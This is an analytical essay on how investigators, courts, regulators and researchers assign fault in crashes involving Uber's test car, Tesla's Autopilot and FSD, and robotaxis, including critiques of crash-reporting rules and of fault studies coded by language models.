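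Green accepts that research and argues that it undermines the board's conclusion. Vasquez had completed the route 72 times without a crash, and Green thinks anyone's attention would have lapsed. Uber had the time and money to prepare for this. He objects to the word "complacency" because it places the fault in the operator's mind. One definition the NTSB quotes, from a NASA report, refers to "self-satisfaction" and an "unjustified assumption" that the system is working. Green also considers the explanation circular, because investigators infer complacency from a crash and then use it to explain the crash.

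The charge of circularity is only partly fair in this case. The camera recorded Vasquez looking away long before the collision, so investigators had evidence of her inattention that did not depend on the crash. But the camera could not record self-satisfaction, and that part of the definition adds a judgment of her character but explains nothing more.

It is also unclear how reliable the system seemed to its operators. According to press reports cited by Macrae, people had to intervene every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. A car that needs help that often should not lead operators to trust it, unless most of the problems were minor. On the final drive, the system disengaged once, about 19 minutes before the crash. An alarm sounded, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. The alarm before the collision sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

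The NTSB had good reasons for emphasizing Vasquez's role. Uber's design made the operator the last safeguard. Vasquez knew that the company prohibited phone use, and the investigators found no sign of fatigue and no gap in her knowledge of the system. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. The board also criticized Uber at length. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers too, because they had removed the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

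Green disputes the calculation, arguing that most drivers would have hit Herzberg, given the poor light, her dark clothes and her unexpected crossing, and that someone supervising automation would have reacted even more slowly. He may be right that the NTSB's estimate is too optimistic for a person on a 73rd lap, but his further claim that looking away made no difference to the outcome is hard to believe. Macrae reports a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second at a normal pace. The car could therefore have missed her by arriving slightly later, without stopping. In most of Volvo's simulations, braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact was enough.

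Green's better argument is that the board does not explain what makes one failure the probable cause and another a contributing factor. If the test is closeness in time, Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors were as close as Vasquez's inattention. If the test is who had the best opportunity to prevent the death, Uber had months to do so. Green also cites a review that found the NTSB named people as the cause in 26 of 27 investigations. That could reflect a bias toward blaming operators, but it could also reflect how often operators make mistakes. In Senate testimony that discussed Tempe, the NTSB linked the large majority of US road deaths to human error.

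### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies. She had working brakes and a clear view, and unlike the Air France pilots, she was not struggling to understand confusing instruments. The NTSB concluded that she was distracted by her own phone. It was therefore correct to call her inattention a cause of the death. The police chief's early claim that neither a person nor a computer could easily have avoided Herzberg was a misattribution, because later evidence contradicted it.

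The term better describes who was punished. Vasquez was the only person prosecuted, although Uber had disabled the factory brakes, delayed its own system's response, removed the second operator and seldom checked whether the remaining one was watching. Each decision made the company rely more on a kind of vigilance that people are known to lack. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' job would be.

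Blaming her did not fully protect the company. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber closed its Tempe operation and settled with the family. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two people and had cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away. Uber also changed the frequency of its own radars, which solved the interference problem and let it leave Volvo's emergency braking on.

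## Tesla crashes blamed on Autopilot or on the driver

Uber paid its operators to watch the road, but Tesla sells driver assistance to the public, so the person who must keep watch is a customer, usually with little training and no supervisor. In the first accounts of Tesla crashes, police and reporters have suspected the software when a driver was in control, and Tesla and a federal regulator have pointed to the driver when the software's design also played a part.

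### The empty seat in Spring

About a day after the 2021 crash in Spring, Newser (2021) reported that the car had crashed "apparently while in autopilot mode". To check the police claim that nobody had been driving, the NTSB needed better evidence than the positions of the two men's bodies.

Security video from the owner's home showed him getting into the driver's seat and his friend getting in beside him. The video alone could not rule out a change of seats on the way, which a relative said he had seen. Krisher (2023), in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, reported that the car's event data recorder, which saves data from just before a crash, showed that the driver's seat belt was fastened and that the accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity" for the last five seconds. The steering wheel was also bent, which the NTSB attributed to an impact.

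Investigators ruled out Autopilot separately. Their tests had shown that Autosteer was unavailable on the street, which had no lane markings. InsideEVs reported that data the crashed car had sent to Tesla also showed no use of Autopilot while the man owned the car, up to its last transmission that day. Cruise control could have been on, but in the tests it accelerated more gently than the crashed car had, and the NTSB concluded that it was off too. That conclusion contradicts what Tesla told investors about cruise control in 2021, unless the company was describing a test drive.

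Both the police account of an empty driver's seat and the news reports implicating Autopilot were therefore wrong. The NTSB corrected the police account six months after the crash and published its full explanation after almost 22 months. The owner's blood alcohol was nearly twice the Texas legal limit.

### The house in Katy

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, another Houston suburb, reached the end of a residential street where traffic has to turn right. It went straight at more than 70 mph, broke through the brick wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance.

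The Next Web reported that "A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also stated as fact that the car was using an automated driving feature, but cautioned that the feature's role, if any, was unclear. The feature was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is more capable than Autopilot and can obey traffic signals and drive on residential streets. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road.

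Within four days, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%". The NTSB confirmed this from the car's data in its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on July 15. It found that the driver had FSD engaged at the time of the crash and had manually overridden it. The driver and Tesla could therefore both have been right, because the system was on while he controlled the speed with the accelerator.

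*Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026) describes court documents that give the driver's fuller account. He said he had been delivering food, remembered using self-driving mode on a highway, and then "passed out". Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Investigators allege that the accelerator was fully down within six seconds and that nobody touched the brake. They found no mechanical fault. They also found searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" on the driver's phone.

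Those searches suggest a motive for pressing the pedal, but they don't establish what he was doing that evening. The car could record how far the pedal went down, but not whether the driver meant to press it, pressed it by mistake or was unconscious. The outcome of a manslaughter trial may depend on which of these happened.

Prosecutors charged him on July 1. In mid-July he was still in jail, with bond set at $150,000 and a hearing due on August 10, according to Covering Katy News. Avila's family has sued him and Tesla. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause, and Bloomberg's *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* put the final report 12 to 24 months away.

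Some journalists drew conclusions from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The Associated Press headline, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), was fairly careful. Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, wrote that the preliminary findings supported Tesla's argument. But The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said that the NTSB had found that the driver, "not FSD", caused the crash, and that this "clears" the software. The site thus overstated the evidence against the driver less than a month after overstating the evidence against the software.

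### Joshua Brown and the fire truck in Culver City

Investigators of Tesla crashes have had to decide how much of a crash the driver's mistake explains. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers had to stay in control. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, closed its investigation without finding a defect. It reasoned that the system required the driver's full attention and that Brown should have had several seconds to see the truck.

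Jack Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern new technology, made this crash the main case in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018). He argued that "self-driving" and "autonomous" are misnomers, because people's assumptions about needs, problems and profits shape what the cars do. He also asked who learns what from a crash. If investigators conclude only that Brown should have been watching, other drivers can learn from that conclusion, but it gives no lesson to the company that built a car he could stop watching.

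The NTSB came closer to answering Stilgoe's questions in September 2017. It blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to stop paying attention. The board asked Tesla and other manufacturers to improve their safeguards. Two years later, Tesla had still not replied, according to *Tesla's Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash* (Levin and Beene, 2019).

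Reports on a second case had better evidence of how little the driver had done. In January 2018, a man was commuting on Autopilot behind a large vehicle in Culver City, near Los Angeles. When that vehicle changed lanes, his Tesla sped up and hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. In the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 51 seconds, about 6 percent of the time. It showed him four visual alerts and sounded one audible warning, but Autopilot kept driving, and his hands were off the wheel for the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds.

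A witness had seen the driver looking down at what seemed to be a phone. The driver said he had been looking ahead, and the NTSB could not determine whether he had been using a phone. He had obtained the owner's manual but had not read it. The NTSB again cited both the driver's inattention and a design that "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task".

Tesla replied that it had adjusted the timing of the warnings and that its customers had fewer accidents with Autopilot than without it. That comparison probably isn't fair, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Even a fair comparison would not address the NTSB's criticism, because a system could prevent many crashes and still make it too easy for a particular driver to look away.

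Brown was inattentive, and later evidence did not reverse that account as it did in the Spring case. The mistake was treating his inattention as the whole explanation, when the NTSB found that Autopilot's design had helped cause it.

### An override before a jury

The most detailed public examination of an accelerator override comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the SUV, and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

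Pressing the accelerator suspended the cruise control's limit on speed but left some other Autopilot functions running, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about which ones. Both sides accepted that Autopilot as a whole stayed engaged, according to CleanTechnica (2025), but Tesla contended that the override had disabled automatic emergency braking. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) instead interprets the trial evidence as showing that steering, emergency braking and collision warnings were still active.

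The distinction matters because the car had detected that it was about to leave the drivable area, yet it neither warned McGee nor braked. According to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, testified that she did not know why. If the driver's foot had disabled the brakes, as Tesla argued, one could still ask whether the engineers should have designed them that way. Otherwise, the brakes had failed to respond to an obstacle in plain view.

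Design can also affect a driver before he touches the pedal. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom, in allowing the case to go to trial, wrote that McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible. The plaintiffs also pointed to the car's record of earlier warnings. When a driver ignored too many warnings, Autopilot was locked out, but only until he shifted into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports 23 of these lockouts in the three months McGee had owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot on roads with stop signs, but drivers could still turn it on there.

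In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million and maintained that its technology had nothing to do with the crash.

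The percentages show how the jurors divided legal fault. They don't mean that Autopilot physically caused a third of the crash, and another jury might have divided the fault differently. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking, the jurors found that Tesla was not to blame.

The judge upheld the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also argue that the jury faulted Tesla for omitting three features that were not standard then: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They add that more aggressive braking would make cars stop for hazards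 that aren't there, and that other cars might hit them from behind.

That last point is serious for anyone designing an override, because a driver sometimes needs to accelerate hard and a car that prevents this could also kill someone. The brief's claim that McGee "overrode every safety feature" is less convincing, because the two sides had agreed that Autopilot remained engaged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the Eleventh Circuit appeal as pending.

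The Katy investigators face similar questions about a newer system. Nobody has yet explained publicly which of FSD's functions remained active when the driver floored the accelerator, or whether any of them should have responded to the house. The result of the but-for test depends on why he pressed the pedal. If he wanted to go faster, he could have done the same in almost any car. If he passed out, or was relying on FSD to make the turn, its design may have mattered.

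### What the car records and who can read it

Disputes like these depend on several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough on its own.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | It stays in the car, and the owner or an investigator can have it read | Speed, pedals and seat belts in the last seconds | Why someone pressed a pedal |
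| Tesla's own logs | The car stores them and sends some to Tesla | When driver assistance was on, and what warnings it gave | What the driver saw or expected |
| Video from homes or the car | Homeowners, the car's owner or Tesla | The car's path, and sometimes who got into which seat | Which software functions were active |
| Tests with a similar car | The investigators who run them | Whether a feature could work at that place and speed | Whether it was on that day |

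Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the contents of the event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Tesla has much more control over its logs, and it is also a potential defendant. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that fire destroyed the car's onboard storage in the crash in Spring, Texas. The logs Tesla had received ended at the car's last transmission, so the NTSB's tests on the street were an important independent check.

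Before the *Benavides* trial, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the last seconds before the crash. An expert they hired recovered the material. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data were there. Without that expert, the jurors would have known much less about what the car had detected.

A driver's honest memory can also conflict with the car's logs. In *Djemil v. Tesla Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023), a driver insisted that he had pressed the brake when his Model X accelerated. His side questioned the reliability of Tesla's evidence, but his own expert studied a log separate from the event data recorder and thought he had probably pressed the wrong pedal. People make that mistake in cars without driver assistance too, and they may sincerely believe that the car accelerated on its own.

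### Counting the crashes in which Autopilot was on

Good logs can often show whether Autopilot was on during a crash, but deciding whether it caused the crash also requires judging what would have happened without it. If another car hits a Tesla from behind while Autopilot is on, Autopilot may not be the cause. It may also have caused a crash despite being off at impact, if it switched off just before and the driver didn't notice. Federal reporting rules partly address this problem by counting driver assistance as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, but they don't determine whether it caused the crash.

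NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, the report that closed a long investigation in 2024, comes closest to comparing alleged with confirmed Autopilot involvement. Agency staff reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They kept 467 and set aside the other 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash fell outside the investigation for some other reason.

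On these figures, the share of allegations that were wrong about Autopilot being on could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The agency did not publish how many of the 489 fell under each reason, and a crash that was another driver's fault may well have involved a Tesla on Autopilot.

Some of the remaining 467 crashes also involved more than a software failure. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally disengaged Autosteer. In the other 145, the car left a slippery road. The frontal crashes resemble the one in Culver City, where the NTSB blamed both the driver and Autopilot's design. For some of the Autosteer crashes, "Autopilot was off" would be true but misleading.

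NHTSA also verified that Autopilot was engaged in all 12 of the owners' complaints it counted. The agency chose which complaints to include, so this count doesn't show what share of all owners' complaints it could confirm.

The agency's "special crash investigations" are even less suitable for this purpose. The Associated Press counted 46 that concerned Tesla's driver assistance over the past decade. Shepardson more exactly described the crashes as "believed to involve" it. NHTSA opens these investigations before it knows whether driver assistance was involved, and it also sent investigators to Spring.

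All of these counts begin with an allegation or a report, so they miss crashes in which Autopilot was on and nobody mentioned it. Tesla misses some of these crashes too. NHTSA found that the company learned of crashes through its cars' data connections mainly when an air bag or similar device had fired, which happens in only about 18 percent of police-recorded crashes. There is no reliable count of how often people wrongly blame Autopilot or wrongly leave it out.

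## Crash reports filed by self-driving car companies

Records of self-driving car crashes depend less on someone making an allegation, because the companies that run the cars must report crashes to regulators even when someone else was at fault. The cars also record much more data than most vehicles. But the companies write the crash reports themselves, and researchers who want to know who caused a crash often have little other evidence.

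The United States has two main public records of self-driving car crashes. NHTSA has collected reports nationwide since 2021 under its Standing General Order, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has collected reports for that state since 2014.

### The federal order

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names, including carmakers, suppliers of driving technology and operators of automated vehicles, so private owners do not have to report. There were 106 named companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

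A company has to act on any notice of a crash, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. This applies even when its car didn't touch anything, if someone alleges that the car's braking or steering contributed to a collision between other road users. What the company must then report depends on the type of automation and the outcome of the crash.

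| Outcome of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with someone on foot, a bicycle or a motorcycle | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
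| Other property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month, but only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

Crash records are much less complete for driver assistance, because carmakers, including Tesla, don't hear about every crash. According to NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. Companies also don't have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars travel, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate crash rates.

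Each report has fixed fields and a crash narrative, a free-text account of what happened. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare: one for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The agency expects about 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and estimates that its staff will review three quarters of them in about 15 minutes each. Apart from redactions and a few fields the agency adds, it publishes the reports as the companies wrote them.

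A company may ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. To hide part of a narrative, the company puts brackets around the words and explains why they should be secret. NHTSA then withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the request.

Many crash reports give researchers no usable narrative because the text is redacted or missing. Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026), in *CRASH*, gathered 7,892 federal reports and dropped those without one. They kept 1,764 of the 1,790 reports on automated driving systems, but only 352 of the 2,582 on driver assistance. Research based on the narratives is therefore mostly about robotaxis and test cars.

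The 2025 revision reduced the companies' paperwork. Previously, they had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update those reports, and they had to file every month even with nothing to report. Two companies involved in the same crash often both had to report it. NHTSA ended these requirements and shortened the form.

The $1,000 limit matters more to anyone counting who was at fault. The previous version covered every crash of an automated driving system. Now a company can leave out a crash in which another driver hit its car and did little damage, but it still has to report equally minor damage when its own car did the hitting. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it designed the limits to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle struck a stationary automated car.

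Suppose a company has 100 crashes that cause only property damage. Other drivers hit its cars in 70 of them, and 28 of those 70 cause damage of $1,000 or less. Under the old rule, the company reports all 100 crashes, and its cars hit something in 30 percent of them. Under the new rule, it leaves out those 28 crashes and files 72 reports, so the share rises to 42 percent even though the cars drive exactly as before. A researcher who compared reports from before and after June 2025 could mistake that change for worse software.

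### California's reports

Nearly all the published research on California uses reports filed under an older rule, Section 227.48 of the California Code of Regulations. A company testing autonomous vehicles had ten days to report any collision on a public road that damaged property or hurt somebody. The rule applied however small the damage and whether or not the software was driving. An authorized representative of the company certified the form under penalty of perjury. The company could attach a police report, but the police did not write the form.

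According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies have instead filed the federal report with the state since April 28, 2026, for both test and deployed vehicles. California has thus adopted the $1,000 limit, and its new totals will be hard to compare with the old ones.

However, the state may learn more about each crash. The California DMV's new regulation requires the "full content" of the federal report, which seems to rule out sending a redacted narrative. Officials can also demand camera footage and technical data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep their sensor data for three years. NHTSA has not gone as far, and in May 2026 it rejected suggestions that it require independent verification of the federal reports. It argued that verification would delay the reports and that it already investigates further when a case seems to need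 it.

### What researchers have concluded about fault

The largest of the California studies, *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers 970 reports dated from October 2014 to March 2026. The researchers gave each report to a language model with 25 questions, including whether the automated vehicle was responsible, and told it to leave an answer blank if it was less than 50 percent confident. The most common crash, with 266 cases (27.4 percent), was another vehicle rear-ending a stopped automated one. The model classified the other road user as responsible in 82.9 percent of all cases and the automated vehicle in 14.0 percent. It marked only two cases as unclear.

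That is surprisingly little doubt, given what the reports left out. The automated vehicle's speed was missing in 76 percent of cases and the other party's in 88 percent. In 71 percent, the researchers' software flagged the description of the vehicles' movements as inconsistent, though some of those flags are probably software errors. Alam and colleagues warn that their figures show "reported attribution" and do not establish who caused the crashes.

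Rwejuna, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *CrashML Analyzer*, analyzed 563 California reports from 2019 to 2024. They found the automated vehicle not at fault in 69.4 percent and fully at fault in 22.6 percent, which leaves 8 percent in between or undecided. They also trained statistical models to predict the "reported faults" from details such as the location of the damage, and the models matched them 96 percent of the time on average. Fault labels can be this predictable without being correct. If the labels were biased toward the companies, a model could match them 100 percent of the time by reproducing the bias.

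Silva and colleagues analyzed the federal reports with another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and got a very different result. The model classified a failure of the automated system as the primary cause in 69 percent of 2,168 cases. Some of those cases involved driver assistance, but that cannot explain the gap with California. Even if all 404 cases outside the automated-driving category were among those attributed to the system, that would leave 1,093 of the other 1,764, or 62 percent.

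Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, and Cruise together account for most of the reports in both sets of narratives. The researchers' instructions probably explain much of the difference. Silva and colleagues told their model that an automated vehicle had failed if its movement contributed to the crash, if it detected or reacted to something late, or if it was stationary but could have avoided being hit. A car can meet one of these conditions in a crash that most drivers and insurers would blame on somebody else.

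In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied federal reports on Level 4 vehicles and coded the driverless crash narratives by hand. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Readers judged what kind of crash each narrative described and whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Overall, 22 percent of the Level 4 crashes were, or may have been, serious enough to report. The automated vehicles rarely struck anything or contributed most to the crash.

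Teoh and colleagues then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to police. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't depend on whom Waymo blamed. But the readers used Waymo's descriptions of each crash's severity to decide which crashes to count. The researchers say hand-coding will not be sustainable as the number of reports grows.

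### Why fault coded from a narrative needs checking

All four teams relied on text from companies that, like Tesla with its logs, may face lawsuits over the crashes. A company can influence a reader without lying. For example, a narrative could accurately state that another car hit the back of a stopped robotaxi but omit that the robotaxi had just braked hard for no reason. Someone coding fault would then reach the wrong conclusion about the crash despite reading the text correctly.

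In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, describes a case in which two robotaxis hit the same vehicle while a truck was towing it on a single trip. The company's account stressed that the towed vehicle was "improperly" positioned. The company later issued a recall to fix the problem, which by definition means there was a safety defect. A researcher with only the company's first account would probably have blamed the tow truck.

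Silva and colleagues asked five researchers from their own group to judge the model's answers on 50 cases. Reviewers who read the same narrative agreed with each other only 53 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the question. They found that up to 68 percent of the cases lacked enough information to tell which part of the automated system had failed. The study reported that the model was 86 percent accurate on whether the vehicle was responsible, but it counted an answer as right if even one reviewer accepted it.

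Raw agreement can also look better than it is when one answer is very common. Suppose two people assigned blame at random, in the same proportions as in Alam and colleagues' results. They would agree about 71 percent of the time:

0.829² + 0.140² + 0.029² + 0.002² ≈ 0.71

If two real coders agreed in 85 percent of cases, their agreement would be only about halfway between chance and perfect. Researchers can correct for chance agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far coders get from chance toward perfect agreement.

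But coders who agree perfectly can all be misled by the same narrative. A stronger check would be to have a separate team judge fault in a random sample of crashes, using police reports, video and sensor data but not the company's account. Comparing the two sets of judgments would show how often the narratives shift blame, and in which direction. Silva and colleagues' reviewers saw only the text of the reports. California officials can now demand the recordings such a study would need, but outside researchers would have to persuade the state or the companies to share them.

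### When a person takes over just before impact

Before assigning fault, a researcher has to decide whether the person or the automation was driving. Under the federal order, automation counts as engaged if it was on, or if an attempt to switch it on failed, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ends. NHTSA keeps this window to allow for handovers and for "mode confusion", when a driver is unsure whether they or the automation is in control. The agency adds that changing the window would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

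*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a presentation by an NHTSA analyst, Espeland (2026), includes a real crash narrative. A test car was driving itself through a parking lot and stopped because another vehicle was backing up. The operator took over and reversed, but the other vehicle kept coming, hit the front of the test car and drove away. The narrative does not give the timing. If the operator took over four seconds before the impact, the coding would depend on the choice of time window.

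| Rule | Coding of the crash |
|---|---|
| Automation on at the moment of impact | Manual driving |
| Automation on within the last 2 seconds | Manual driving |
| Automation on within the last 5 seconds | Automated driving |
| Automation on within the last 30 seconds (federal rule) | Automated driving |
| No window (California's former rule) | Reportable either way, with the driving mode as a separate item |

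If the operator had taken over 40 seconds before the impact, the crash would not have belonged in the federal record. The other driver backed into the car in every version, so a change in coding doesn't necessarily change who was at fault. California's new rule on storing sensor data has a similar problem because it refers to collisions "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". Read literally, that might exclude a crash four seconds after a takeover.

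The window can have a large effect on totals. Espeland's presentation covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 through June 2025, including 303 in which cars or other light vehicles sideswiped each other while traveling in the same direction. With the 30-second window, the car with the automated system struck the other vehicle in 18 of these. If we count only crashes in which the system was still on at impact, the number falls to nine. In eight of the nine excluded crashes, a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off. The totals don't show whether each driver steered badly or took over too late to escape a situation that the software had created.

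This problem is shrinking for robotaxis as companies remove the safety drivers. The system was off at impact in 39 percent of the light-vehicle crashes from the second half of 2021, but in about 4 percent of those from the first half of 2025. The problem remains important for driver assistance because a driver can always step in, as the one in Katy, Texas, did by pressing the accelerator.

### Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes

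For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of an automated driving system to redact the narrative in every crash report it filed. It argued that publishing the narratives would harm it financially because competitors could use the information to judge its progress. In 2026 it filed new versions without the redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes all of them. The crashes took place in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026, and every report listed the automated system as engaged and a safety monitor as present.

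| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the stopped Tesla | 6 | Three vehicles from behind, a bus, a pedicab and a motor scooter |
| Another vehicle hit the moving Tesla | 2 | An SUV from behind, and a car backing up in a parking lot |
| A dog ran into the Tesla | 1 | The Tesla had slowed and steered away |
| The automated system drove into something stationary | 5 | A chain, a trailer hitch, a utility pole, a curb and a parked tow truck |
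| The Tesla hit a curb after a puncture | 1 | Uneven pavement had damaged the tire |
| A remote operator drove into something stationary | 2 | A metal fence and a construction barricade |

In July 2025, the automated system stopped at the side of a street and did not continue. The safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Someone suffered a minor injury. In January 2026, after another request for help, a remote operator drove a Tesla into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Anyone who relied on the "engaged" field would have attributed both crashes to the software rather than to the remote operators. The software did contribute to the July crash by getting stuck.

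While the narratives were secret, a critic of Tesla could blame its software for all 17 crashes, and a supporter could blame other drivers. Electrek concludes that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. The table supports this, though only narrowly without counting the remote operators, because other road users and the dog account for nine of the 17. The five collisions with stationary objects are the clearest evidence of a weakness in the software, since nobody else was moving. All five happened at 18 mph or less, and none caused an injury.

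These proportions have the same weakness as the fault studies, because Tesla wrote the narratives. The crashes also all happened after the 2025 revision, when Tesla no longer had to report minor damage from other vehicles hitting its cars, so there may have been more such crashes than the table suggests.

The most serious injury occurred when an SUV hit a Tesla from behind as it was yielding in a right-turn lane. The Tesla had stopped, then crept forward at up to 2 mph. Its safety monitor later reported pain and sought medical help. The SUV driver would normally be considered at fault, but Electrek asks whether overly cautious driving makes such collisions more likely.

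### Whether blameless crashes should count

Koopman uses a more extreme version of that problem to argue against counting only the crashes that a robotaxi caused. In the example, a robotaxi brakes more suddenly than human drivers expect, so people keep hitting it from behind. The other drivers might be at fault every time. But if the robotaxi crashes twice as often as an ordinary car, its passengers face more danger, and a count of at-fault crashes would not show that added danger.

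Koopman also argues that companies improve what they measure. If a company advertises only its at-fault crashes, it has less reason to teach its cars to avoid other people's mistakes. He describes a crash in which a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car, injuring one person in each vehicle. The company assigned most of the fault to the speeding driver. That may be a reasonable way to divide legal responsibility, but the left turn was still dangerous.

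There are also good reasons to record fault. Koopman lists several given by supporters of the practice: a company should not lose public trust over crashes that others caused, the cars' sensors make it easier to establish what happened, and insurers already keep data based on fault. Tesla's crashes illustrate the first reason. An engineer would learn little about the driving software from a scooter hitting a stopped car, but could learn a lot from the crashes involving the chain and the utility pole.

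Waymo does not appear to resemble Koopman's imaginary robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended its driverless cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended cars with human drivers. Researchers could discover this result, which favors Waymo, only because the company had to report crashes that it did not cause.

Counting deaths without regard to fault requires a rule for crashes that involve several vehicles. Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles involved, so the shares add up to the total number of deaths. Waymo had been involved in a three-vehicle fatal crash and a seven-vehicle one, which gives it 1/3 + 1/7, or just under 0.5 deaths. For comparison, he assumes that human drivers average one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Their chance of at least one fatal crash over that distance is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent, which he considers roughly comparable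 to Waymo's figure.

That comparison mixes a probability (63 percent) with a number of deaths (0.5). Under the same assumption, the expected number of fatal crashes over 100 million miles is one, so Waymo's record looks somewhat better than Koopman suggests. But that record is based on two crashes, and he acknowledges that there is far too little data to be confident about the long-term rate.

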